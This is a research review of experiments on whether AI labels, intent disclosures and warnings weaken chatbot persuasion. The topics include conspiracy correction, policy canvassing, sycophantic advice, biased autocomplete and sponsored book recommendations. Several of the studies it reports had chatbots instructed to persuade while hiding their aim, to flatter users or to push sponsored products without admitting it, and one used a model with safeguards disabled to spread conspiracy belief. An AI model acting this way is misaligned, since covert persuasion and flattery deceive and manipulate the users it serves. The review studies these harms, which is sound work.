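Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, studied the question in conversations. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and then exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of it. Half were told they were talking to an AI and half to an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a neutral or a human-like style.

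Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the description of the chatbot nor its style made a significant difference. The data were about 518,000 times more likely under the explanation without these influences than under the one with them, a ratio called a Bayes factor. This is less decisive than it sounds, because the ratio covers six possible effects at once and, spread evenly, would be about nine to one against each.

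"Expert" was also a vague description. In comments at the end, 45 per cent of the expert group clearly described their partner as human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5 per cent) than the AI group (42.7 per cent), but the result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief.

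A later experiment found that a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs substantially less when it was presented as an AI than when it was presented as a person. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 554 British and American adults who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them for three rounds, presented either as an AI or as a person: a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group talked with the chatbot about the fire service. Belief fell by about 7 points in the AI group and about 13 in the "human" group, and hardly changed in the control group.

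Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and the AI as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. In a statistical analysis, only perceived neutrality helped explain the difference in persuasion. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI to be more persuasive, on the theory that people feel less judged by a machine and think it less biased.

Part of the gap may exist because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their "human" partner was real. This left about 180 people in that group, perhaps the more trusting ones. If the doubters had been kept and had changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, the gap would have shrunk from about 6 points to 4. If they had not changed their minds at all, it would have been under 2. However, the excluded participants resembled the others in age, education and initial belief. The "human"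 partner also had a backstory and realistic delays, so the label was not the only difference between the two groups.

Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from Boissin's. People may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their health, and public attitudes to AI may have become more negative between the two studies. Other health research fits the first explanation. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

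Both conversation experiments compared an AI with a supposed person. They therefore measure what a chatbot gains by impersonating someone, not what a chatbot that nobody mistakes for a person loses when it is labelled. If Ballot and colleagues are right, a truthful provenance label could matter a good deal on a fake social media account that argues about vaccines.

### Labels on an obvious chatbot

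An AI label has had no detectable effect on persuasion when people already know they are using a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found an average shift of 13.1 points with the label, half a point more than without it.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a more personal subject in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. Sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter and agree with its user, can make people less willing to repair a quarrel. Some participants saw a banner above the whole conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human."

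The banner made no significant difference to how much people trusted the chatbot, how objective they thought it was or whether they would use it again. Participants shown the banner felt just as sure that they had been in the right as those who weren't (an estimated effect of 0.05 standard deviations), and were no more willing to apologise or make amends (0.03). Since every participant talked to the same flattering chatbot, the experiment can't show how much it influenced them, and therefore how much influence a label could have removed, but earlier research had found that a similar chatbot had a measurable influence.

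### Ratings of labelled text

Labels more often change people's ratings of a text than their views on its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a news article about universal basic income to 3,861 British adults recruited through a random sample of addresses. Half saw a line at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the article. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a 5-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a 4-point scale. Support for the policy differed by 0.022 points on a 5-point scale, which was not statistically significant.

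The accuracy penalty was 0.16 points smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the technology seem more normal. They ran the study in mid-2024, when a separate survey found that only 7 per cent of people in Britain used ChatGPT weekly, so the penalty may have shrunk since.

Kim, Lee and Park (2026) combined 31 studies of news and found a similarly small penalty, with readers rating news labelled as AI-written slightly less credible than news labelled as human-written. The penalty was larger when the AI label was false and a person had written the article, so experiments that put false AI labels on human writing may exaggerate the effect of an accurate label. In *Equally Credible?* (Ptaszek and Metzger, 2026), participants rated news articles and social media posts as mostly equal in credibility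 whether they were labelled as AI-written or human-written, with a slight advantage for posts labelled as human-written.

An experiment in China suggests that a label can also make readers worse at telling true from false. In spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight popular-science posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were accurate, and four repeated rumours about food safety or disease prevention that experts had debunked. Each post appeared either without a label or under a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

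Without a label, readers rated the credibility of accurate posts about 0.84 points higher than that of false ones on a 5-point scale. The label eliminated this difference by lowering the ratings of accurate posts by about 0.21 points and raising those of false posts by about 0.71. The proposed explanation is that people associate machines with objectivity, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more credible, but also with a lack of human expertise, which makes a careful explanation less credible. The experiment didn't test this directly.

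The study used only four false posts, so the result may depend heavily on those particular texts. The increase for false posts about food was more than a point among people with average attitudes to AI, well above the overall figure. Over half the participants were in their twenties, and all participants knew in advance that some posts would be wrong. They might also have taken the word "detected" to mean that the platform had checked the post. The researchers asked a single question about credibility after each post and didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs or habits changed. The finding is a good reason to test labels on false as well as true material, but it is only weak evidence that AI labels promote misinformation in general.

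Labels on images have a more predictable effect. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A picture of a flooded street is no longer evidence of a flood if a machine made it, but the revenue figures and reasons in a written argument for paying college athletes are equally good or bad whoever wrote it.

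### Why lower ratings can leave persuasion unchanged

In Wang and colleagues' study, people thought the labelled article less accurate but supported universal basic income just as much. They may have judged the source when asked about accuracy, but drawn on political views they already held when asked about the policy. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings of a political message's quality didn't necessarily predict how much it persuaded people.

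People may also dislike the use of AI without doubting the content, for example because they think a newspaper should have paid a journalist to write it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which readers found AI-labelled news less trustworthy even though they judged it accurate and fair. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in the people and organisations that disclosed it, because it made their work seem less legitimate.

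Some of the gap between labels' effects on ratings and on persuasion may arise because the experiments were too small. Suppose a message moves readers by 10 points, and a label makes them give it 5 per cent less weight. The label then reduces persuasion by half a point. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed 500 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 3 points. Detecting a difference one-sixth that size would take 36 times as many people, or 18,000 per group, because the number required rises with the inverse square of the difference. Labels could therefore reduce persuasion in proportion to a small drop in ratings without any of these experiments detecting it.

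Wang and colleagues measured support only after people had read the article, and everyone read a version of it, so it is also unclear how much the article changed people's views. If it persuaded hardly anyone, there was little persuasion for the label to reduce. The label also came at the end, when readers might already have formed an opinion.

Flattery may influence people differently from argument. Besides the plain AI banner, Ibrahim and colleagues tested one that warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." This warning reduced trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.18 standard deviations and made the chatbot seem less objective. But people felt just as understood and cared for as they did without it, and it didn't significantly change how right they thought they had been. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that labels change people's considered opinion of the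 chatbot, while the comfort of being agreed with still influences them. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it has flattered them.

The confidence interval for that warning extends to a reduction of 0.19 standard deviations in how right people felt, so it may still have a modest benefit. Ballot and colleagues' results suggest that opinions of the source and persuasion are sometimes linked. Their participants thought the AI was less neutral than the supposed human, and it changed their minds less. The difference in perceived neutrality was about half a standard deviation, much larger than the usual penalty for an AI label, but people may have been looking for reasons to distrust the speaker on this subject.

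### From a single message to a conversation

An advantage of experiments with fixed messages is that everyone reads the same words, so any difference between the groups must come from the label or from chance. In a conversation, the label may change what the user types, and therefore how the chatbot replies. In Boissin and colleagues' study, people who thought they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary than those who thought they were talking to an expert. This made no detectable difference to persuasion, but a label that led people to ask shorter or blunter questions could affect the advice they received.

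A chatbot can also answer the doubts that a label raises. A user who distrusts a figure can ask for its source and get a convincing reply, accurate or not, while a reader of an AI-written article can only ignore the figure or look it up. Results from one format may therefore not apply to the other. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports a meta-analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang, which found that AI sources influenced behaviour more than human ones in one-way communication, such as newscasts, but not in live chats.

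Experiments that show each person one message also do not measure how a label affects the text around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which putting warnings on disputed content made the items without warnings more credible. It also describes a study of Airbnb profiles by Jakesch and colleagues, in which attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Social media feeds contain such a mixture, but a chatbot's replies all come from one source and carry the same label, so users have no unlabelled replies to compare them with.

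In some ways, a provenance label has a better chance of making a difference on a fixed message than in a chatbot conversation, because the reader is less likely to know already that a machine wrote the text. Even so, the AI label made no measurable difference to participants' views in Gallegos and colleagues' study. These studies measured people's views straight after one article, message or conversation, so none of them tested the effect of long use. Someone who consults the same chatbot every day for a year has time to forget that it is a machine, or to stop caring.

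## Experiments telling users that a chatbot is trying to persuade them

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labelling the chatbot as AI did not change its influence, but a longer notice that also disclosed the chatbot's purpose cut that influence by about half. Another team found a similar reduction with a general warning about AI persuasion. But people who learned that a chatbot was meant to talk them out of a conspiracy theory still changed their minds, and warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't help its users.

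### A notice quoting the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in late July 2026 with participants from Prolific, an online research panel. Each participant rated one of 60 policy proposals, discussed it with a chatbot and rated it again. The researchers chose proposals on which an earlier study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had found people relatively easy to persuade. The survey described the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and had instructions to act as a canvasser who persuades with facts, studies and expert opinion.

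The 509 people in the control group saw a plain chat window. Another 494 first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. Banners above and below the conversation repeated the point.

The remaining 497 people saw the same card with an intent label added. A highlighted box began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would argue for and said the chatbot had been told not to admit it was trying to persuade. Below the box, the card quoted the first part of the chatbot's instructions and listed the kinds of evidence it would use. This group's banners also said the chatbot was instructed to change the user's opinion. Participants had to wait at least ten seconds before continuing past either card.

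Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points with the intent label, compared with 12.6 in the control group and 13.1 with the AI label. Adjusted for people's starting views, the AI label's effect was 0.06 points (90 per cent confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08).

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check that they hadn't missed an effect of the AI label. They decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible. The data ruled out anything larger, but the label could still have reduced persuasion by about 2 points, or a sixth.

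The intent label reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (95 per cent confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 issues, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the statistical method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the overall average. The reduction was also similar in the more persuadable half of the issues (7.6 points compared with the control group) and the less persuadable half (6.2 points).

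Nearly everyone in the AI-label group remembered the label, while 79.1 per cent of the intent-label group remembered being told about the chatbot's purpose. If the intent label affected only the people who remembered it, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points. This estimate is too high if the label also influenced people who later forgot it.

Participants who saw the intent label were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Their persuasion knowledge averaged about 5.2 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.6 in the control group. The control group's score was already above the midpoint, so the label mostly strengthened a suspicion people already had. The intent-label group also reported more counterarguing (looking for flaws in the chatbot's case and thinking of objections to it), scoring about half a point higher on a 7-point scale than the AI-label group.

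The transcripts support these reports. Among people who saw the intent label, 15.5 per cent used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in either of the other groups. The people who saw this label also wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they did not resist by ending the conversation early.

This pattern fits the persuasion knowledge model, but it doesn't prove that counterarguing caused the resistance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing after participants had given their final opinion, and someone who has just reported an unchanged opinion may be more likely to remember having argued. Some participants may also have understated how much their opinions had changed, to avoid looking gullible after an explicit warning. The transcripts show disagreement before the final rating, however, so this is unlikely to explain the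 whole effect.

The main difficulty is that the label disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method and its order to conceal the goal all at once. The order to conceal could explain much of the label's effect, since it showed that the campaign was willing to deceive people. An honest campaign would have no such order to disclose, so its label might have a much weaker effect. Separating the effects of the three disclosures would require showing each one to a different group.

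The intent label also damaged the campaign's reputation. People found its methods less acceptable, by 0.34 points on a 7-point scale, and supported a stronger "sponsor penalty", by 0.35 points. The sponsor penalty was based on whether people thought an organisation using this approach was untrustworthy, deserved support, harmed its own cause and should be held publicly accountable. The AI label had no such effect, so a deployer has more reason to resist an intent label than an AI label.

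### A general warning about AI persuasion

A warning may work even if it doesn't describe the particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short text explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present information selectively, and can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate". Participants who saw it then had at least three exchanges with a chatbot that, in most cases, argued against their initial view.

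In one study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either factual or emotional appeals. The outcome was a score combining answers to four questions about housing policy with a choice of which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation. The warning reduced the shift in this score by 1.81 points out of 100. In another study, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, but this effect was just short of statistical significance.

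A third group in the Grok study saw the general warning plus a statement that the chatbot had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with the question. This reduced the shift by 3.50 points, only 0.27 more than the general warning alone. People can probably work out which side a chatbot is arguing from its first reply. However, the reported test implies a margin of error of about 3 points either way on that difference, so naming the direction could still reduce the shift a good deal more.

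Combining the studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). The average reduction in points was 2.06, less than a third of that from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent label and about a quarter of the 8.42 points by which unwarned people moved on average. The 48.1 per cent estimate is higher than a quarter because the researchers calculated a percentage for each of 32 comparisons and then averaged them, which gives a different result when the size of the shift varies widely between topics. "About half" is a reasonable summary, but it depends on this method.

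Another feature of the design could make the warning look less effective than it was. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Because the chatbot usually argued against a person's initial view, this drift looks like persuasion. Suppose 2 points of an 8-point shift are drift, and a warning reduces the shift by 3 points. The warning has halved the actual persuasion, from 6 points to 3, but has reduced the measured shift by only 38 per cent.

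The warning had no significant effect on participants' general trust in AI, which was 0.83 points lower on a 100-point scale than in the unwarned group. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that people became more careful about political persuasion without rejecting chatbots in general.

### Telling people that the chatbot favours the other party

People can also resist a chatbot that is right because they suspect its politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Over three rounds, GPT-4.1 tried to persuade each person of the economists' view, with instructions not to invent evidence or deceive.

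Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it against their own party. Republicans read about material from progressive websites and the mainstream media, and Democrats read about material from cable news and conservative websites. A stronger version added information about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Neither version disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to persuade, so these messages weren't intent labels.

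Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 points with the shorter warning and by 0.86 points with the stronger one. The warnings therefore reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 per cent respectively. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34.4 per cent of those given no warning completely abandoned it, compared with 22.1 per cent of those given the stronger warning.

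As in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, people who were warned argued more. Those who saw the stronger message wrote more to the chatbot. They were also more combative, according to an AI model that compared pairs of transcripts, but not clearly more dismissive. Afterwards, they trusted AI slightly less and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions.

Another group read an even-handed notice saying that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities. The tables in an earlier version of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) show that this notice weakened the correction by only 0.03 points. The margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 17 per cent, but the notice clearly had less effect than the partisan ones. A vague reminder that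 chatbots are imperfect is therefore a poor substitute for Orchinik and Rand's warning, which mentioned manipulation.

### Warnings that made no measurable difference

*Just the facts*, by the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues, tested eight versions of a conversation in which GPT-4 tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. An earlier experiment by Costello's team had found that such conversations work. According to Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed*, people often suggested to Costello that the conversations worked because a chatbot seems neutral, whereas people defend their views more stubbornly against a human opponent.

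In the new experiment, some of the 1,297 participants were told that the chatbot aimed to change their minds, and others had to debate it. The conversations still reduced belief in the theory in both cases. They also reduced belief when the chatbot kept its replies short, and when it supplied facts without otherwise trying to persuade. They failed only when the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting any evidence against the theory.

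The study was too small to show that disclosing the aim did not reduce the chatbot's effect. If the eight groups were about equal, each had around 160 people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI conversations. Halving that effect would remove about 0.22 standard deviations, which is roughly the margin of error when comparing two groups of 160. A simple comparison would therefore detect a halving only about half the time. Adjusting for participants' initial beliefs would make detection more likely, but the study would probably still miss a reduction of 28 per cent.

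The other failed warning concerned a writing assistant. In two experiments published in *Science Advances*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write short essays on public issues. As some of them typed, an AI model suggested phrases that favoured one side, which they could accept with the tab key. In the first experiment, these suggestions moved opinions on standardised testing by nearly half a point on a 5-point scale (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). They had more influence than a list of the AI's arguments shown before writing. Even the users who accepted none of the suggested words, about 30 per cent, shifted their opinions.

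Most users thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, so the researchers expected a warning to help. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some learned about the assistant's bias before they started, and others right after they finished. Neither group's views shifted less than those of people who received no warning, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

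Naaman described a warning that the AI would be biased, while Scientific American's own summary describes one about possible misinformation. The difference matters because someone looking out for false statements could easily miss a suggestion that is true but one-sided. The groups were also fairly small. The second experiment had at least four, including the people who wrote without suggestions, so they averaged at most about 275 people each.

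### Why the results differ

| Study | What people learned | When | Topic | Truth of the message | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's goal, method and order to conceal its goal | Before and throughout the chat | 60 policy proposals | 95.7% of factual claims rated accurate | Reduced by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbots can have instructions to persuade or manipulate; some people also learned the direction | Before the chat | Housing and 15 political questions | Contested issues, with reasonable arguments on both sides | Reduced by 48% |
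| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT may favour the opposing party | Before the chat | Six economic misconceptions | Economists' consensus, with instructions not to deceive | Reduced by 23% or 28% |
| *Just the facts* | The AI aims to change the person's mind | Before the chat | Conspiracy theories | Factual evidence against the theory | No reduction detected |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | Before or after writing | Four public issues | Deliberately one-sided | No reduction detected |

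Timing explains little of why some warnings worked and others didn't. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their label on the screen throughout the conversation, but the other two successful warnings appeared only beforehand. A reminder may matter more in a long conversation than in one lasting a few minutes. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning next to each biased suggestion would have worked better. That is possible, but people warned just before writing a short essay may well have still remembered the warning as they wrote.

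The accuracy of the message doesn't explain the difference either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot and the one that debunked conspiracy theories both relied on mostly accurate facts, yet the intent label halved persuasion in one study and a statement of the AI's aim made no detectable difference in the other. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning's effect didn't vary significantly across topics or between factual and emotional appeals.

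Wording probably matters more. The three successful warnings all gave people a reason to distrust whoever was behind the chatbot. One exposed a campaign that was hiding its purpose, one raised the possibility of manipulation, and one associated the chatbot with political opponents. Trying to change someone's mind is less suspicious, since a doctor or a teacher may do the same. People discussing a conspiracy theory with a chatbot in a research study also have little reason to think that anyone stands to gain from correcting them.

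Research on medical decisions also suggests that wording can matter when the information is the same. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told participants what percentage of an AI system's recommendations were wrong, presenting this to some as the system's accuracy and to others as its risk of error. The risk-of-error wording did more to stop people following incorrect recommendations.

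Part of the difference could come from what people already knew. Someone who describes a conspiracy theory and receives a rebuttal doesn't need a notice to see that the chatbot disagrees. But the unwarned participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study also tended to think the chatbot was trying to influence them, and the label still had a large effect. Prior knowledge can't fully explain the difference unless the conspiracy believers were much more certain of the chatbot's aim.

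Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when a chatbot is correcting a factual belief. On a policy question, a suspicious person can accept every fact and still give more weight to other considerations. This is harder with a conspiracy theory once the chatbot has refuted the specific evidence for it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results show that warnings can affect persuasion about factual beliefs too, but their warnings appealed to party loyalty, which may have given people a separate motive to hold on to a mistaken belief.

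A more basic difference between the writing assistant and all the chatbots is that its autocomplete suggestions become part of what the user is writing. A chat window makes it easy to argue back, as warned users did in two of the successful studies. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have adjusted their opinions to match their essays, inferred their opinions from what they had written, or found the suggested arguments easier to bring to mind. None of these processes requires trust in the AI, so a warning that reduces trust would have little effect on them. A chatbot that drafts a user's speech or letter to a newspaper may influence the user in a similar way, even if the same user would resist the chatbot's arguments in a debate.

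There is fairly strong evidence that a warning can weaken political persuasion by a chatbot. It comes from three research teams, several language models and more than 6,800 participants. The experiments in which warnings failed used smaller groups and rather different tasks, so they limit that finding more than they contradict it. None of the experiments involved shopping, where "Sponsored" labels are the more usual disclosure.

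### The cost to accurate persuasion

Reducing a chatbot's influence looks less desirable when its claims are true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used AI models to identify 12,681 factual claims in their study's conversations and check them against the web. The models rated 95.7 per cent of the claims accurate, so the intent label halved the influence of a chatbot that mostly stated correct facts.

Resisting accurate facts can be reasonable, because an advocate can mislead by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose a neutral adviser would present a favourable study 80 per cent of the time if a policy were good and 30 per cent of the time if it were bad. An advocate, who searches harder for support, would present one 95 per cent of the time for a good policy and 80 per cent for a bad one. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that the policy is good should become about 73 per cent confident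 if the neutral adviser presents a favourable study, but only about 54 per cent confident if the advocate does.

If this person thinks the two kinds of adviser are equally likely, their confidence should rise to 61 per cent. A truthful intent label would reduce it to 54 per cent, removing more than half of the increase. These numbers are invented, but a careful reader could respond to an intent label in this way, much as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did. The label would do harm if it led people to reject the study's findings altogether, or to ignore a fact that would matter whoever mentioned it.

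DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows clearer harm, at least for anyone who accepts the economists' consensus, because the warnings led people to keep more of their mistaken beliefs. Republicans and Democrats received opposite warnings about the same chatbot's bias, and both warnings weakened its corrections. A politician who wanted to protect a popular misconception could exploit this by accusing chatbots of favouring the other side, without rebutting their claims.

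In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version of the model with its safeguards disabled was as effective at increasing belief in the theory as at reducing it. If a warning halved both effects, the harm it prevented in a misleading conversation would equal the benefit it lost in an accurate one. Whether a warning does more good than harm therefore depends on how often chatbots mislead people.

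If a new false belief did as much harm as a correction did good, such a warning would be worth giving only when more than half of the conversations carrying it were misleading. If the false belief did three times as much harm, the threshold would fall to a quarter. A general warning on every chatbot would appear above many accurate answers, so the share of misleading conversations might not reach either threshold. An intent label appears only where someone has instructed the chatbot to persuade, so more of the conversations carrying it are likely to be misleading, although a chatbot used in a public health campaign would have to carry one too.

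*Just the facts* gives some hope that such a campaign could be open about its aim without losing much of its effect, though a larger study would be more reassuring. The reputational damage in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is also a concern, because a campaign that disclosed its purpose could lose public support to a rival that didn't. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that chatbots could help governments inform the public, and that people's dislike of the method could spread to the causes it promotes.

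None of the five studies gave the same warning before both misleading and accurate conversations, so it remains unclear whether any of these warnings reduces persuasion more when the conversation is misleading. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general. Their finding on trust in AI doesn't settle which of these effects warnings have, since someone can trust AI as much as before and still reject a particular true claim.

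### Warnings in everyday use

In all the chatbot experiments, people had a conversation that was certain to involve persuasion, which may be rare in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

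The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single openly persuasive conversation. The main obstacle to quiet persuasion was a lack of opportunities to discuss basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40 per cent of the targeted users never had a conversation that mentioned it.

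An intent label that halved these effects would therefore make a much larger difference in the open conversation, where the chatbot's aim is already fairly obvious. On the quiet chatbot, the label would have little persuasion to prevent and would be easier to ignore. The researchers paid users to have at least ten conversations a week, or about 80 over the whole period, and on average only two or three of those conversations mentioned basic income. A permanent banner would have been irrelevant to nearly all the rest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their label's effect may weaken as people get used to it.

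An intent label could also work better in everyday use than in an experiment, because people could refuse to talk to the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to complete two rounds of conversation before they could continue with the survey. Ten people left after reaching the intent-label card but before chatting, compared with five for the AI-label card. These numbers are too small to show that the intent label drove people away. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas someone who receives an unwanted campaign message can close it.

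The three studies in which warnings reduced persuasion measured opinions only in the same session, so it is also unclear how long the protection lasts. In a separate test on Velez and colleagues' platform, a chatbot that presented social media favourably shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. If people forget a warning sooner than they forget the argument, some of the persuasion the warning prevented could happen later.

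## Experiments with "Sponsored" labels in chatbot recommendations

Online shops and search engines mark paid listings with the word "Sponsored", and the simplest rule for shopping chatbots would be to require the same label. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro found that a "Sponsored" label combined with a warning did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a promoted book.

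### Five ways of promoting a book

The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each picked one title from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle books and expected to receive it. Software randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore similar to the others in quality and price on average, and someone choosing without influence would pick one about 20 per cent of the time.

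One group used an ordinary search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups asked a chatbot for recommendations. Each person's chatbot ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Each time a chatbot searched the catalogue, it got five books, one of them sponsored. For the first chatbot group, the sponsored book was only listed first, with its usual catalogue description. For the second, the system prompt instructed the chatbot to push sponsored books hard and never admit it. The third group's chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read beforehand that it would promote some products, and each of those products carried a "Sponsored" label. The fourth group's chatbot was instructed to persuade without arousing suspicion, partly by keeping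 its descriptions similar in length.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
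| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The recognition score comes from two questions. People who did not say they had noticed bias scored zero. Those who did picked out the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the percentage of their picks that were sponsored.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade users. Sponsored sales were 14.8 percentage points lower with the chatbot that hid its intent than with the labelled one. A retailer choosing between these two approaches would therefore sell more sponsored books by pushing hard under a label. Retailers might readily accept a labelling rule for this reason, which suggests that the rule may not protect buyers well.

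### How much the label could have done

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8). Salvi and colleagues had planned for about 400 people per group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 points. They would have needed nearly 1,200 per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 5.7 points.

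Persuasion had raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points, compared with the chatbot that only put those books first. A fall of 5.7 points would cancel about a sixth of that increase. The interval extends to a reduction of 44 per cent, so it narrowly excludes the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found with their political intent label. A reduction of a quarter, about what DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings achieved, is well within the interval.

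The labelled and unlabelled groups were also in separate experiments two weeks apart, so random assignment could not ensure that they were alike. Sponsored choices were 12 to 14 points lower with the label for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, 3 points lower for Qwen and 12 points higher for GPT-5.2. With only about 80 people per model in each group, chance could easily explain these differences between models.

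### Noticing the promotion

Among people who had read the warning and been shown the labels, 60 per cent said they hadn't noticed any bias. They may still have noticed the labels, since the question was whether the assistant's recommendations were biased, and someone might reasonably think an openly marked advertisement isn't. Nobody asked participants whether they remembered the label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered which books were sponsored but didn't take this into account when judging the chatbot's advice.

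Participants mainly struggled to notice the bias at all, and those who did notice it usually picked out the right books. In the labelled group, 87.3 per cent of the books they picked out were sponsored, compared with 80.1 per cent in the group with no label.

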